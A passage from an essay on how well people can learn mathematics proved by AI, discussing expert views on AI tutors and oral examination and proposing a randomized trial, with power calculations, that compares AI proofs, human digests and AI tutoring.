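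He still expects people to want human teachers and cites the unpopularity of online lessons during the pandemic. Koberda replies that a future AI might be better company than most people. Students' dislike of those lessons doesn't show what helps them learn, and humans taught them anyway. StudentBench found AI and human tutors equivalent overall for exam preparation, but a new research-level proof is much harder to teach.

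In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao reports that AI explanations often cover trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly, though he expects them to improve. He also describes the First Proof project, in which experts judged AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten, at least one AI system wrote a solution that needed only minor changes or none. The experts' grades do not measure what readers learned from the solutions.

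Koberda and Kontorovich agree that if AI can write excellent mathematics, a paper no longer shows that its author understands it. Kontorovich would rely on oral questioning. He estimates that it takes three to five years to absorb a deep piece of mathematics, and that someone who hasn't done so can be spotted within three to five minutes of a job talk. Koberda worries that oral questioning would favour eloquent people and native speakers. He also suggests that students try to reconstruct an argument alone a few days after an AI helped them understand it. That exercise is close to a delayed test, and researchers could use it to compare ways of teaching.

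### A trial with mathematicians

Researchers could randomly assign mathematicians to groups that spend the same number of hours on the same result. One group would read the AI's original proof, another would read a human digest, and a third would work with an AI tutor that had the original proof but not the digest. A control group would learn only that the result is true and spend the time on background material. Knowing that a result is true can itself be a valuable hint, since Gowers had thought about the unit distance problem without considering that the conjecture might be false.

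The unit distance proof would suit a pilot because the AI's version and a digest already exist, and readers need only a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory to follow the digest. But many specialists already know the idea, so the main trial should use less famous results, perhaps from OpenAI's October release, with newly written digests.

A week or more later, everyone would take a supervised test without AI. It would include new problems that need the idea and others where the idea looks useful but fails, as with distinct distances. To reduce errors in the answer key, the problem writers could have an AI prove each answer and use Lean to check the proof. Examiners who did not know which group each person was in would then question everyone about their reasoning. Other examiners could mark transcripts to limit the advantage of confident speakers.

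Research problems are so hard that many participants might solve none of them, but a measure that Gowers describes could help detect partial learning. He and his colleagues judge a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. In the trial, participants who got stuck would receive prepared hints one at a time. Someone who needed one hint when the control group typically needed four would have learned something.

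The trial would not have to be huge. Suppose people solve 30% of the problems after reading the AI's proof and 50% after reading the digest. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level requires about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.20² ≈ 90 answers per group.

With six problems per person, that is 15 people per group if all answers are independent. But one person's answers tend to be correlated, and a correlation of 0.2 would double the number to 30 per group, or 120 people in all four groups. Fewer people would be enough if everyone studied several results, each in a different form.

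The scores would also give a learnable share. If the control group solved 10% of the problems, the digest group 50% and the AI all of them, the digest would have closed (50 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 44%, of the gap on those problems. As in other teaching studies, this share would be at most a lower bound on what people can learn. If the tutor group did at least as well as the digest group, that would support the assumption that AI can explain new mathematics as well as people can. The Riemann proof is too long for any such trial, but researchers could start with a single lemma from it.
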